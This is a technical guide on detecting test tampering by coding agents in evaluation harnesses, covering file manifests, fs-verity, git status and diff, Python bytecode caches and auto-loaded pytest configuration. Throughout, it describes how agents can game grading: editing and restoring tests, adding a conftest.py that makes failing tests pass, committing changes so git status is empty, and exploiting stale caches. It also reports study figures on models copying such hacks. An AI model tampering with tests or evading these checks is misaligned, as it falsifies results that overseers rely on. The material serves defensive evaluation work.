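where eᵢ is the entry for the i-th path and ‖ means joining end to end. If the root digests from before and after the episode match, then all the recorded attributes in W match too. The harness can establish this by comparing 32 bytes. If they differ, it compares the two manifests entry by entry to find out where.

The entries hashed into the root digest have to include the file names. If a harness sorted the files by name but hashed only their contents, renaming a test file without changing the order would leave the root digest the same, although the test runner might no longer recognise the file as a test. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that stores an agent's run as a directory of files and seals it with a root digest. A later improvement extended that seal to cover the file names.

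NovaFabric also treats the directory as untrusted once the agent's program has run. It removes and records any links, pipes or device files it finds there, and never follows them. A program that builds manifests needs to check each path's type before opening it. Otherwise, it could follow a link and hash files outside W, or open a named pipe, which passes data between programs, and wait forever.

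#### Files that were not there before

The standard command `sha256sum --check` checks files against a saved list of digests. It detects changed and missing files but not new ones, because a new file has no line in the list. In the pricing project, it would miss `tests/conftest.py`.

The harness therefore has to list the directories again after the episode and compare the paths from both times. If P0 and P1 are the sets of paths in the two manifests, and M0(p) and M1(p) are the entries for a path p, the differences are

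D = { p in P0 ∪ P1 : M0(p) ≠ M1(p) }

A path with no entry in one manifest counts as absent at that time. For configuration files outside the watched directories, the harness also needs a list of the names the test runner could read. Watching `pyproject.toml` alone does not detect a new settings file beside it that the test runner also reads. Putting every such name in W from the start, and recording the missing ones as absent, makes the new file detectable.

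docs.rs' *agent-sandbox*, the published source code of a sandbox for AI agents, contains a compact version of the whole procedure. It reads a directory tree, stores a SHA-256 digest for each file, reads the tree again later, and reports created, modified and deleted files. This code handles additions correctly. But it records only contents, so it would not detect a test script that had lost its execute permission. It also skips files over 50 MB to save memory. A large fixture could change without any report, and one that grew past the limit would appear as deleted. Hashing files in small pieces would avoid the limit, because a hash function does not need the whole file in memory.

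### A manifest for the pricing project

With W set to `tests/` and `pyproject.toml`, the manifest before the episode could look like this. The digests are invented and shortened to four characters, and the example shows only one of the cache files. No entry is a link, so there is no column for link targets.

```
path                               type       mode  digest
pyproject.toml                     file       644   5c1e
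tests                              directory  755   -
tests/__pycache__                  directory  755   -
tests/__pycache__/test_pricing.pyc file       644   90ab
tests/expected_totals.json         file       644   b7d4
tests/test_pricing.py              file       644   42fa

root digest: d03b
```

After the episode, the harness builds a second manifest and compares the two:

| No. | File | Before | After | Result |
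|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `src/pricing.py` | No entry | No entry | Outside W |
| 2 | `tests/expected_totals.json` | b7d4 | 16c9 | Modified |
| 3 | `tests/test_pricing.py` | 42fa | 42fa | No difference |
| 4 | `tests/conftest.py` | Absent | 3f08 | Added |
| 5 | Bytecode cache under `tests/` | 90ab | e27d | Modified; caches under `src/` are outside W |
| 6 | `scratch.py` | No entry | No entry | Outside W, and absent both times |
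| 7 | Settings file in the home directory | No entry | No entry | Outside W |

The check raises a tamper flag for the same three reasons as in the overlay example. The main difference is that the overlay kept a copy of the test that was edited and restored, while the manifest contains no sign that the test was written to. The cache may contain indirect evidence. By default, Python stores the source file's modification time in the compiled copy, so recompiling after the edit can change the cache even though the test's original text has been restored.

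Adding the settings file to W would detect the change in the last row, whichever filesystem the file is on. Widening W would not detect `scratch.py`, because that file did not exist at either measurement.

A changed digest shows that the contents differ, but not how. From `b7d4` and `16c9` alone, nobody can tell whether the agent changed a total or only the indentation. The harness should save a copy of every file it flags, because the agent's environment may no longer exist when somebody wants to inspect the change. The originals are usually still in the repository or the container image.

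### When to measure and where to keep the result

The harness should compute the first manifest after it finishes setup, so that its own changes do not look like the agent's, and before the agent acts. If it computes the manifest too late, some of the agent's edits become part of the baseline and the comparison cannot detect them. Kim and Spafford advised administrators to build Tripwire's database in single-user mode, when nobody else could alter the files.

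They also recommended keeping the database on read-only media so that an intruder could not edit it. Similarly, a harness can store the manifest on its own machine, outside the agent's environment. If the full manifest has to stay with the episode's other files, the harness can keep the root digest in a protected log. Any later change to the manifest would produce a root that differs from the logged one.

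The program that computes the digests needs the same protection. Agents often have administrator rights inside their containers and could, in principle, replace the tools there. To guard against this kind of replacement, Tripwire does not rely on system commands such as `diff` or `sum`. A harness can run its own hashing program from outside the container.

As with an overlay, the harness computes the second set of checksums after all the agent's processes have stopped and before grading starts. It can also freeze a copy of the files, then hash and grade that copy, so that nothing can change a test between hashing and grading.

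When several episodes run one after another in the same workspace, each needs its own baseline. Using the final manifest of one episode as the starting manifest of the next is convenient, but it makes any tampering that nobody investigated part of the new baseline. Tripwire's users had a version of this problem because files kept changing for unforeseen reasons, and they rated the ability to update the database among the tool's most important features. Kim and Spafford warned against automating those updates too much, and thought reviewing them was as important as reviewing the reports of changes.

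### Changes that the agent undid

A comparison of two manifests reflects only the files' states when the manifests were made. If M0(p) = M1(p), an agent may have left the file at p unchanged or changed it and then restored it. A better hash function would not distinguish these cases, because the altered version was never hashed. A digest also cannot show that an agent read a file it should not have. Atinafu and Cohen pair the evaluator's hash with logs of file access and a comparison of reported and trusted scores.

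The harness can take more measurements. Suppose it builds a manifest after every *turn*, meaning one reply from the language model and the commands that it triggers. With root digests R0, R1, …, Rk for k turns, it raises a flag if

Rᵢ ≠ Rᵢ₋₁ for any i from 1 to k

Computing checksums after each turn detects a change that is still present when the turn ends, even if the agent later reverses it, and shows in which turn the change appeared. The harness can then save the altered file immediately or stop the episode. This method misses a change that the agent makes and undoes within one turn. It also misses a change that a background process makes between measurements, unless the harness pauses all processes while it reads the files and the change is still present.

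More measurements also mean more flags to review. An agent looking for a bug may add a print statement to a test and remove it ten minutes later. The two-point check does not flag this harmless edit, but the check after every turn flags it twice, once when the agent adds the statement and once when the agent removes it.

The time required depends on the size of W. If the harness hashes 500 MB per second, for example, a 20 MB test directory takes 0.04 seconds, or about 8 seconds over 200 turns. A 2 GB tree with all the project's dependencies takes 4 seconds, or more than 13 minutes over 200 turns. Opening many small files can take longer than hashing their contents, so the real time may be well above these estimates. A harness can reduce it by hashing all of W only at the start and end of the episode, and a few important files after each turn. Tripwire's users could make a similar compromise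 by running a quick 32-bit checksum every hour and the slower cryptographic functions once a day.

### fs-verity, a digest that the kernel enforces

All the methods so far detect a change after it has happened. The Linux feature fs-verity ties a file to a digest and blocks writes to it. Debian's *fsverity.rst*, a copy of the kernel's documentation, lists support for it in the ext4, f2fs and btrfs filesystems.

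When a program turns the feature on for a file, the filesystem builds a *Merkle tree*, a hierarchy of hashes. It divides the contents into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then packs those hashes into new blocks, hashes those blocks, and repeats until only one block remains. The hash of that block is the root. A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes, so 128 fit in a 4,096-byte block and each level is about 128 times smaller than the one below. A 1 GiB file has 262,144 data blocks, and the levels above them have 2,048, 16 and 1.

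The kernel then refuses to open the file for writing. Whenever a program reads part of the file, the kernel checks that part against the tree and returns an error if they do not match. This check needs only the blocks on the path from the data to the root, so the kernel does not rehash the whole file. A harness can also get the file's digest in constant time. This digest covers the file's size as well as the root and differs from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same contents, so the harness must compare it with another fs-verity digest.

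fs-verity protects a file's contents but not its name or place in the directory. Programs can still rename or delete the file, change its permissions, or put an unprotected file in its place. Many text editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, so an agent could update a protected test this way without meaning to bypass the protection. fs-verity also doesn't prevent programs from adding new files to the same directory. A harness therefore still has to list the directories and record permissions, and it has to check every protected path after the episode. A missing fs-verity digest suggests that something replaced the file, even if the text is the same. A matching digest shows that the contents are the same, but not that the file is the original, because a program could have turned on fs-verity for a new copy.

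The gain is small for most test files. A file that fits in one block has essentially no hash tree, and according to the documentation, ordinary hashing of the whole file is simpler and a bit faster if a program has to read all of it anyway. The method is more useful for large fixtures that the tests read only in part.

fs-verity can also protect an overlay's baseline. With metadata-only copy-up and the overlay's `verity` option on, the kernel stores the lower file's digest when it copies up the metadata, provided that the lower file already has fs-verity enabled. Brown explains that if anything later alters or replaces the lower file, access to it through the overlay fails with an error. The kernel does not stop an agent from editing such a test through the overlay, however. Opening it for writing creates a full copy in the upper layer, and a copied file loses its fs-verity protection.

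## What git status and git diff can and cannot show

Most projects that agents work on are already in git, so a record of the original files usually exists before anyone sets up a check. Git stores snapshots of a project, called *commits*, and `git status` and `git diff` compare the current files with them. These commands mainly help developers decide what to commit next, while a check for tampering has to establish how the files differ from the ones the agent received. The two comparisons often give the same result, but an agent can alter tests and still leave `git status` empty.

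### The three states that git compares

Git keeps track of up to three versions of a file. *HEAD* is the current commit, usually the latest on the branch. The *index*, or staging area, holds the versions that will go into the next commit. The *working tree* is the files on disk. Developers edit a file in the working tree, stage the new version (copy it into the index) with `git add`, and save it with `git commit`, which creates a new HEAD.

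A file is *tracked* if the index lists it. According to Git's manual page, `git status` lists differences between HEAD and the index, differences between the index and the working tree, and untracked files that no ignore rule covers. The `--porcelain` option is suited to scripts because its format stays the same across Git versions and user settings. Each line starts with two characters. The first shows how the index differs from HEAD, and the second shows how the working tree differs from the index.

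| What happened | `--porcelain` (version 1) | `--porcelain=v2` starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked file edited | ` M path` | `1 .M` |
| Tracked file edited, then staged | `M  path` | `1 M.` |
| Tracked file deleted from disk | ` D path` | `1 .D` |
| File renamed, then staged | `R  old -> new` | `2 R.` |
| New, untracked file | `?? path` | `?` |
| Ignored file, listed only with `--ignored` | `!! path` | `!` |

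If an agent moves a test with `mv` and stages nothing, `git status` lists a deletion and an untracked file, not a rename. Scripts that read this output should use `-z`, which separates file names with a zero byte so that names containing spaces or line breaks are read correctly. In version 1 of the porcelain format, `-z` also puts the new name of a renamed file before the old one, reversing the usual order.

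Neither character in the status code shows a direct comparison between HEAD and the working tree. If an agent edits a test, stages the edit and then restores the file on disk, the code is `MM`, even though the file on disk matches HEAD. Staging stores a copy of the altered text inside the `.git` directory. That copy would preserve the version of `tests/test_pricing.py` that the overlay and the manifests both lost. But an agent can run an altered test without staging it, so a harness can't rely on finding a copy there.

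Version 2 adds each file's permissions and *object names*, the digests git uses to identify stored contents. It gives object names for HEAD and the index but not for the file on disk, so a harness that needs a digest of the agent's version has to compute it. Git also records fewer attributes than the manifest did. It stores a file's type and whether it is executable, but not its owner or other permissions, and it does not track empty directories.

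### Cached attributes and the "racy git" problem

Reading every file every time `git status` runs would be slow in a large project, so the index also stores some attributes of each tracked file. Hamano's *Use of index and the "racy git" problem*, part of Git's documentation, lists them as the file's type and execute permission, size, owner and group, inode number, modification time and time of last metadata change. If they all still match, git normally treats the contents as unchanged without reading them. On Hamano's computer, comparing the more than 20,000 files of the Linux project took 2.22 seconds when git read them all and 0.14 seconds when it relied on the attributes.

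Git also checks the time of a file's last metadata change, which gives stronger evidence than size and modification time alone. The kernel updates this time whenever the file's contents or attributes change, and programs have no ordinary way to set it to a value they choose. The `core.trustctime` setting can turn this check off for people whose backup software keeps changing that time.

Comparing file attributes can miss a change when two writes come close together. Suppose git records `tests/expected_totals.json` in the index while the total is 108, and a program changes the total to 110 in place within the same second. The file size stays the same, and git on Linux compares times only to the second by default, so every attribute matches although the contents differ. *The git index race condition* points out that a second is a long time for an operating system. Git's developers call this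 the "racy git" problem.

Git has two safeguards:

1. If a file's modification time is the same as or later than that of the index file, git compares the contents even when the attributes match. In the example, git wrote the index in the same second as the edit, so it rereads the totals and detects the change.
2. Git may later rewrite the index, for instance because somebody stages another file. The index then has a newer time than the totals, and the first safeguard no longer applies. So when git writes the new index, it sets the stored size of any doubtful entry to zero. The real size doesn't match, which prevents git from treating the file as unchanged.

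The race should rarely affect a harness. A bigger weakness is that git stores the attributes in `.git/index`, which the agent can usually write to. A harness can avoid relying on them by building a new index from the starting commit with `git read-tree`. The new index has no stored attributes, so git has to read the files.

Running `git status` can also destroy evidence, because by default it updates the file attributes stored in the index. In the pricing project, the agent edited and restored `tests/test_pricing.py`, so the file's modification time no longer matches the one in the index. This mismatch is a sign that something wrote to the test, but the next `git status` removes it by rereading the file, finding the original text and storing the new time. A harness can preserve the mismatch by copying the index first or by running `git --no-optional-locks status`, but the agent may well have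 already run `git status` itself.

### Why a clean status does not mean unchanged files

An empty `git status` shows that HEAD, the index and the working tree agree, except for files git skips. An agent can change HEAD, the index and the rules for skipping files, often during ordinary work.

Many agents commit their work when they finish. The new commit becomes HEAD, and an altered test then matches it. The comparison should therefore use the commit from which the agent started:

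```
git diff --name-status <starting-commit>
```

Running `git diff` against the starting commit compares that commit with the files on disk, so it includes committed and uncommitted changes. It omits untracked files, which the harness has to list separately. The harness should save the full commit identifier, not the branch name, because each new commit on a branch moves the name to a new snapshot. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks, compares each agent's work with the starting commit for this reason. It also flags any attempt in which the starting commit is dated after the container started, which could mean that something replaced the commit.

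#### Ignored files and index settings

Ignore rules can hide a new file, such as a configuration file that the test runner loads automatically, but not an edit to a test that Git already tracks, because they apply only to untracked files. Git reads these rules from `.gitignore` files in the project, from `.git/info/exclude`, and from a file in the user's home directory. A diff normally shows changes to a tracked `.gitignore`, but not to the other two.

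The `--ignored` option makes `git status` list ignored files, and `--untracked-files=all` makes it list new files individually instead of naming only their directory. A harness should specify both. Some developers turn off git's search for untracked files because it is slow in large projects, and `--porcelain` does not override that setting.

Markers in the index can also affect how git checks tracked files. *Assume-unchanged* makes git skip checking a file for changes, which saves time on slow filesystems. *Skip-worktree* is for working trees that contain only part of a repository. According to Git's documentation, people often use these markers to make git ignore their local edits, although this is unreliable. A test file may therefore have a marker for an innocent reason, but its absence from `git status` is then weak evidence that nobody changed it. Running `git ls-files -v` shows which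 files have a marker.

Git can also get its list of changed files from a separate monitoring program, which the repository's settings can name. If an agent could have edited those settings, running `git status` may start a program the agent chose. This is a good reason not to run git directly in the agent's repository on a machine that needs protection.

#### What is inside .git

Git leaves the `.git` directory out of every diff. That directory usually contains the repository's local settings and its *hooks*, scripts that git runs automatically at certain points, such as before a commit. Collabnix's *Reviewing Agent Changes*, a tutorial on running agents in a sandbox, gives a harmless example of the risk. The user asks an agent to create a hook that prints a greeting, then closes the sandbox. The next commit on the user's own machine runs the hook.

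Hooks affect grading if the grader uses git, for example to check out the original tests. Local git settings can also change what a diff shows. Heiner and colleagues flag settings that rewrite diffs, and the step that collects the agent's changes does not rely on the repository's git configuration.

A harness can add the hooks, `.git/config` and `.git/info/exclude` to the watched set W and check them with a manifest. Adding the whole `.git` directory would cause many false alarms, since even `git status` can rewrite the index. Hooks may be elsewhere if a setting points to another directory or if several working trees share one repository, so the harness should record their location before the agent starts.

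### Comparing with a trusted copy

A harness could deal with each of these problems separately, but it is simpler to leave the agent's `.git` directory out of the comparison:

1. After setup, and before the agent acts, copy the project to a place that the agent cannot reach.
2. When all of the agent's processes have stopped, copy the project out again.
3. Leave `.git` out of both copies and compare them with the harness's own git:

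```
git diff --no-index --name-status /trusted/project /collected/project
```

`git diff --no-index` compares two directories without using an index or a commit. It doesn't apply ignore rules, so its output includes every new file. It returns a nonzero exit code if anything differs, so it's easy to use in a script. Recent versions of Git also accept a list of paths to compare, such as `tests` and `pyproject.toml`.

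Used this way, git does much the same job as the manifest. It needs a full copy of the project, but it can show what changed within a file. Without `--name-status`, the output would include the expected total before and after the edit. The harness can also apply the resulting patch to a clean copy of the project before grading.

Heiner and colleagues collect the changes and grade them inside the agent's container, so their grader can run the agent's code in the environment where the agent wrote it. This also gives them more to protect, so they check the hash of the grading program, look for altered system packages, and stop any processes the agent left running.

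### Edits from before the agent started

People who prepare environments for agents often have to edit a project to make it run, for example by pinning a dependency's version or changing a test command. If they leave those edits uncommitted, a diff against the starting commit will list them as if the agent had made them. This can affect nearly every episode on a project. In *FrogNano*'s evaluation, about 200 of 220 diffs from the Sphinx project contained identical setup edits, which the researchers told their reviewing model to ignore.

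The harness should save a diff of these edits before the agent starts, but subtracting it afterward takes some care. Suppose that whoever built the environment changed a dependency in `pyproject.toml` without committing the edit:

| What the agent does to `pyproject.toml` | In the final diff against the starting commit? | Did the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | Yes | No |
| Changes a pytest setting | Yes | Yes |
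| Restores the committed version | No | Yes |

Removing every file in the saved diff from the final list would eliminate the false alarm in the first row, but it would also discard the real change in the second. The change in the third row isn't in the final diff.

A reliable method is to recreate the baseline S0 by applying the saved diff to a clean copy of the starting commit, then compare the result with the agent's final files. The harness also has to save any untracked files, because `git diff` leaves them out. It can avoid these steps by committing the setup edits before the agent starts and comparing the agent's final files with that commit. The trusted copy in the previous section already includes the setup edits, because the harness makes it after setup.

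### The pricing project in git

Suppose that the starting commit contains the project's five files, that setup left no other edits, and that the agent has not committed anything. `git status --porcelain` prints three lines:

```
 M src/pricing.py
 M tests/expected_totals.json
?? tests/conftest.py
```

The table compares this result with git's output if the agent commits all its changes, and with the result of checking the whole project against a trusted copy.

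| No. | File | Plain `git status` | `git status` after a commit | Trusted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `src/pricing.py` | Modified | Nothing | Modified |
| 2 | `tests/expected_totals.json` | Modified | Nothing | Modified |
| 3 | `tests/test_pricing.py` | Nothing | Nothing | No difference |
| 4 | `tests/conftest.py` | Untracked | Nothing | Added |
| 5 | Bytecode caches | Nothing, because git ignores them | Nothing | Modified |
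| 6 | `scratch.py` | Nothing | Nothing | No difference |
| 7 | Settings file in the home directory | Nothing | Nothing | Outside both copies |

Within W, plain `git status` reports the changed total and the new configuration file. It leaves out the caches, which were enough to raise a tamper flag in the overlay and manifest checks. This is arguably the most useful of the three lists for a developer who wants a quick look at an agent's work, but a harness cannot rely on it because a single commit empties it.

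Commits can also preserve intermediate versions. If the agent had committed the altered `tests/test_pricing.py` and then restored the file in a second commit, `git log` would list both commits unless the agent had rewritten history.

### Checks in everyday development

A developer who uses an agent on their own project can often manage without a separate trusted copy, especially if they review the changes themselves. Committing any unfinished work first and noting the commit's identifier gives them a clean baseline and makes mistakes easier to undo. Among the reports of file misuse for which Zhong and colleagues could determine whether recovery was possible, 31% described misuse that was easy to reverse, for example with `git checkout`. Another 17% involved partial data loss, such as the loss of uncommitted work.

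Collabnix recommends checking `git status`, `git diff` and the hooks after every session. For less predictable tasks, it suggests giving the agent its own branch and reviewing it with `git diff main..my-feature`. This command compares the latest commits on the two branches, so it omits uncommitted edits. If colleagues have added tests to `main` since the branch was created, the diff also shows those tests as deleted, as if the agent had removed them. `git diff main...my-feature`, with three dots, avoids these false deletions because it compares the agent's branch with the last commit the two branches have in common.

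Teams can automate the comparison with *continuous integration* (CI), a service that runs checks on each proposed change. A check on the pricing project's tests might use this command:

```
git diff --exit-code --name-status --no-renames \
  origin/main...HEAD -- tests pyproject.toml
```

The command returns a nonzero exit code if anything under `tests/` or in `pyproject.toml` differs. The `--no-renames` option makes git list a moved test as a deletion and an addition. CI systems that download only the latest commit must be configured to fetch more history, or git won't find the branches' common ancestor.

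A CI service usually works from a fresh copy of the committed files, so the agent's hooks, index markers and uncommitted files don't reach it. `tests/conftest.py` can affect the CI run only if it is committed, and then the check will list it. But the files that define the CI checks are often in the same repository, and an agent may be able to edit those too. The team should add them to the watched paths and load the check from the main branch or from outside the repository.

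The team also has to decide whether the check should block a change or require a review. Most of the agents' pull requests in Milanese and colleagues' study changed test code, so blocking them all would stop a lot of legitimate work. Requiring a review is more practical. To reduce the number of reviews, the team could limit the check to modified and deleted tests, but new configuration files such as `conftest.py` should still be reviewed because they can change how existing tests run. Blocking makes more sense for files that no ordinary task should change, such as expected results that another team maintains.

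## Generated files, caches and other things the checks miss

The overlay and manifest checks flagged the pricing project's bytecode caches, and plain `git status` ignored them. Neither result is much help, because checks that flag caches do so in almost every episode where an agent runs the tests, and checks that ignore them miss files that can affect the grade.

To decide which files a check should watch, it helps to ask what the test result depends on. Let E be the set of everything that can affect it. An item x belongs to E if, in some state of everything else, changing x would change the outcome of at least one test. The item may be a file, a file that doesn't exist yet, or something that is not a file at all, such as an environment variable. The check compares only the watched set W, so its *coverage gap* is

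G = E \ W

meaning the items in E that are not in W. If an agent tampers only with items in G, the check raises no flag. Items in W but not in E have the opposite effect, because they can raise a flag without affecting any test.

Part of the gap is deliberate, because `src/pricing.py` is in E but the agent's task is to change it. The rest is the problem. In the pricing project, it includes the caches under `src/`, every installed package that the tests import and possibly the settings file in the home directory. Some of the benchmarks that *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited grade the final state of the agent's container, which can make the gap larger still because anything in the container may be in E.

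### Build outputs, snapshots and test-runner caches

Many projects test code that a build generates. The build may compile C code into a library that Python imports, or turn the description of a data format into source code. An unchanged digest for the C file doesn't show that the library matches it, because the library may be left over from an earlier version or something may have altered it since the build.

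It is better for a harness to delete the library and rebuild it from the agent's final source files than to watch it for changes, because any honest build may change it. The rebuild should start in a clean directory, because tools such as `make` usually compare modification times to decide what to rebuild and may keep an old output. The build script and the generator's settings belong in W, since they determine what the rebuild produces.

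Snapshot files belong in W rather than on the list of generated files to skip, even though a program writes them. A *snapshot test* compares a program's current output with a stored copy of earlier output, so the stored copy contains the standard for the agent's work, just as `tests/expected_totals.json` does. Tools for these tests usually have an option that replaces the stored copies with the program's current output. If the harness did this before grading, the output of the agent's code would become the expected output, and the snapshot tests would pass whatever the code did. If the harness replaces snapshots at all, it should restore them from the originals.

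Test runners write files of their own. Pytest, for example, records which tests failed in the last run and can rerun only those tests or run them first. A grader that reruns only the failed tests might skip most of the suite because of a record left by the agent's last run. Deleting the record before grading or using a fixed command that runs every test avoids this.

### How Python decides whether a cached file is current

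Before Python runs a module, it compiles the source into bytecode, a compact form that the interpreter executes. It saves the result in a `__pycache__` directory so that the next run can skip compiling. If a cached copy exists, Python has to determine whether it still matches the source. *PEP 552* (Peterson, 2017) set out the current rules for this, which took effect in Python 3.7.

Each cache file starts with a header of four 32-bit words. The first identifies the bytecode format, and the second shows how Python should check the file. The other two hold either the source file's modification time and size or a 64-bit hash of its contents.

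| Kind of cache | What the header records about the source | What Python does before using the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp (the default) | Modification time and size | Compares both with the source file's current attributes |
| Checked hash | Hash of the contents | Hashes the source and compares the results |
| Unchecked hash | Hash of the contents | Nothing, provided that the source file exists |

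Peterson wanted builds to be reproducible, so that the same source files always give the same bytes. A modification time in the header prevents this, because two copies of the same source can have different times. The unchecked kind is for systems where something else, such as a package manager, keeps the caches up to date. Timestamps stayed the default because they are faster to check. In the mailing-list discussion of *PEP 552*, Peterson had no measurements but was sure that looking up a file's attributes takes less time than reading and hashing the whole file.

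By default, Python loads a module's cached bytecode without reading the source if the source file's modification time and size match those recorded in the cache. A matching digest for `tests/test_pricing.py` in the manifest shows that the source is unchanged, but Python might still be running bytecode compiled from a different version.

This can happen by accident. Bayer (2017), in *SourceLoader uses stale bytecode in case of equal mtime seconds*, reported that Python uses an outdated cache if a program changes a source file twice within a second and the size stays the same. The cache's header stores the source's modification time in whole seconds, even on filesystems that record it more precisely. Suppose an agent's script replaces one digit in a test, runs the test and restores the digit, all within the same second. The source is back to its original text, but the cache's header still matches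 it, so the next run loads the altered test from the cache.

Nick Coghlan, a Python developer, thought the odds of running into this were already very low, partly because people need time to switch from editing code to running it. Bayer replied that some programs generate modules automatically. Coding agents are closer to Bayer's case, since they can edit and run code from a single script. The error can also hurt an honest agent if the grader runs the cached version of a faulty calculation that the agent has just corrected. The issue was still open in June 2021, when the test in a proposed patch needed more work.

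Hash-based caches avoid this accident, but the hash covers only the source. Python doesn't check that the bytecode after the header was compiled from that source, so a harness shouldn't treat a valid header as evidence against tampering. Peterson wrote that the security of the hash was not a concern, which is reasonable for a feature meant to keep caches up to date.

Python's command-line options only partly help. According to the Python documentation's *Command line and environment*, `-B` stops Python from writing caches, but Python still reads existing ones. `--check-hash-based-pycs always` makes Python check every hash-based cache against its source, but has no effect on timestamp caches, the kind most projects have.

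Deleting the caches solves the problem more simply. The harness can do this in the copy that it is about to grade:

```
find /grading/project -type d -name __pycache__ -prune -exec rm -rf {} +
```

Python then has to compile each module from its source, so the digest of the source is again evidence of which code runs. The same step also removes the compiled test files that pytest keeps in those directories. Pytest rewrites assertions to print more helpful error messages, and it checks its own compiled copies by time and size too.

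The command has two limits. It covers only the project, but installed packages have caches elsewhere. Some projects also include compiled modules without source, which sit beside ordinary modules and not in `__pycache__`. The harness can't rebuild those, so it should leave them in place and add them to W.

### Configuration that loads automatically

A new file can change a test result even when no existing file changes. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied agents that submit a solution along with any supporting files. The software that runs each agent writes these files to a working directory, and the evaluator then adds its own test file there and runs pytest, which loads configuration from the same directory. Some submissions included a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. Checking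 the test file for changes would not have caught this, because the evaluator added that file after the agents had finished.

Hu and colleagues identified these cases with a second evaluator that doesn't run pytest. It loads the solution in a separate process, calls the function with the same inputs, and compares the output with the expected values as text. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it contained a known method of manipulating the evaluation, passed pytest, and failed the second evaluator.

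Agents also copied the method from each other. Hu and colleagues showed each model ten passing submissions to other tasks, written by an agent that had learned to cheat, mostly with configuration files. Afterward, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed hacks, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Models copied the configuration-file method more readily than one that ends the test run early. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because configuration files look like ordinary test infrastructure. Human reviewers may also mistake them for it.

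A manifest that covers new files would detect this kind of configuration. But two of the three methods in the study were in the solution code, where a file check can't treat changes as suspicious. The remedy is to keep the solution out of the process that decides the result, as the second evaluator does.

Python can also run code before a program starts. The Python documentation's *site* page describes start-up files that installed packages can provide for this purpose. According to Debian's copy of the documentation, Python also looks for optional customization modules, including one in the user's own package directory. These locations are usually outside the project, so a check on the repository doesn't cover them.

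### Installed packages and state that is not a file

The test runner and the libraries that many tests use to compare values are installed packages, and all of them are in E. Agents often have good reasons to install or upgrade packages, and a manifest of the package directory would flag each of these changes.

A harness can avoid most of these flags by grading in a new environment, with an empty home directory and packages installed from the project's dependency list. If it uses the original list, a correct solution that needs a new package will fail. The harness should instead use the agent's version of the list and put that file in W, so that a reviewer checks a few changed lines rather than thousands of changed files.

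Environment variables are in E but not on disk. According to the Python documentation, `PYTHONPATH` affects where Python looks for modules and in what order. Changing it can make the tests import a different copy of a module even if every watched file is the same. A variable that an agent sets in its shell normally disappears when the shell closes, but it remains if the grader runs in the same shell. A start-up file in the home directory can also set it again in a new shell.

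The grader should therefore start with only a short, explicit list of environment variables. Python's isolated mode, described in LLVM's copy of the documentation, ignores all variables whose names begin with `PYTHON`, as well as the user's package directory. It also stops Python from looking for modules in the current directory, so some test suites need changes to run in this mode. Isolated mode doesn't protect the main package directory, which has to come from a trusted image.

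Tests may also connect to a database or local web server that the agent started and left running, and that process may hold data in memory or run code that is no longer on disk. The harness can remove this state by stopping all of the agent's processes and restarting the services from known files. It also has to reset the database's contents, because they can outlast the process.

### Estimating what the tests depend on

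A harness can get a first estimate of E by recording which files the tests use. It should do this before the agent starts, on a trusted copy of the project, preferably with a correct solution in place:

1. Delete the caches and build outputs, then rebuild whatever the tests need.
2. Run the tests under a program that logs file access. On Linux, `strace` can do this:

```
strace -f -e trace=%file -o /trusted/trace.txt python -m pytest tests
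```

3. Turn the log into a list F of the files that the run opened, with full paths. Leave out temporary files that the run itself created.
4. Remove the files in W and the source files that the agent is supposed to change. The remaining files are the part of the gap that the trace has found.

The `-f` option includes processes that the tests start. Deleting the caches first matters because, when a source file has a current cache, Python checks the source file's attributes but opens only the cache. A list of opened files taken from the log would then leave out the tests themselves.

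For the pricing project, F would include the test file, the expected totals, `pyproject.toml`, `src/pricing.py` and probably hundreds of library files. It would also show whether the tests read the settings file in the home directory. If they don't, and nothing else suggests that they could, the agent's change to that file is unlikely to affect the grade. F probably wouldn't include `.gitignore`, which git reads but pytest doesn't need.

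The main weakness of this method is that it can miss files that don't exist during the trusted run, since a program can't open them. `tests/conftest.py` is one such file, so it isn't in F, although pytest would load it if it were there. The `%file` setting helps because it also records failed lookups. Pytest looks up `conftest.py` by name, so the log contains a failed lookup for it, and the harness can add the path to W as absent.

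Some missing files don't leave even a failed lookup. When Python searches for a module, including the optional customization modules, it usually reads the names in a directory and checks them in memory. If the module isn't there, Python moves on without asking the kernel for it. Similarly, a test runner that loads every file matching a pattern reads the directory and opens only the files it finds. The harness should therefore watch the directories that the tests search, along with the configuration names in the test runner's documentation.

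A trace also covers only one run. A different solution may import other modules, and a failing test may read files that a passing one doesn't. Combining traces from several solutions, including some that fail, gives a better estimate. Even then, F is a lower bound on E because it doesn't include environment variables or the files of a database server that was already running.

### How much to watch

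Adding all of F to W would close much of the gap, but the check would then flag ordinary work. How often it did so would depend on which files the harness adds. Suppose agents tamper in 20 of 1,000 episodes: 12 times with tests or expected outputs, five times with configuration, twice with packages or home-directory files, and once with a cache or build output. Suppose also that honest agents change something in these four groups in 5%, 2%, 8% and 95% of episodes respectively, independently of each other. These figures are invented, but the last is realistic for agents that run the tests.

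If qᵢ is the share of honest episodes with a change in group i, the share that raises a flag is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₖ)

for the k groups in W. The 980 honest episodes then give these results:

| Watched set | Tampering episodes flagged, out of 20 | Honest episodes flagged, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and expected outputs | 12 | 49 |
| The same, plus configuration | 17 | 68 |
| The same, plus packages and home directory | 19 | 141 |
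| The same, plus caches and build outputs | 20 | 938 |

Adding configuration finds five more cases and produces 19 more false flags, which seems well worth it. Adding caches and build outputs finds one more case and produces 797 false flags. If honest agents changed these generated files in only half the episodes, the last row would still have 560 false flags.

Rebuilding the generated files gives a better result. The harness watches the first three groups, deletes the caches and build outputs, and recreates them before grading. It still flags 141 honest episodes and 19 of the 20 with tampering. It misses the remaining one, but the altered cache or build output is gone by the time the grader runs. People who want to know how often agents tamper with such files can keep a copy without flagging the episode.

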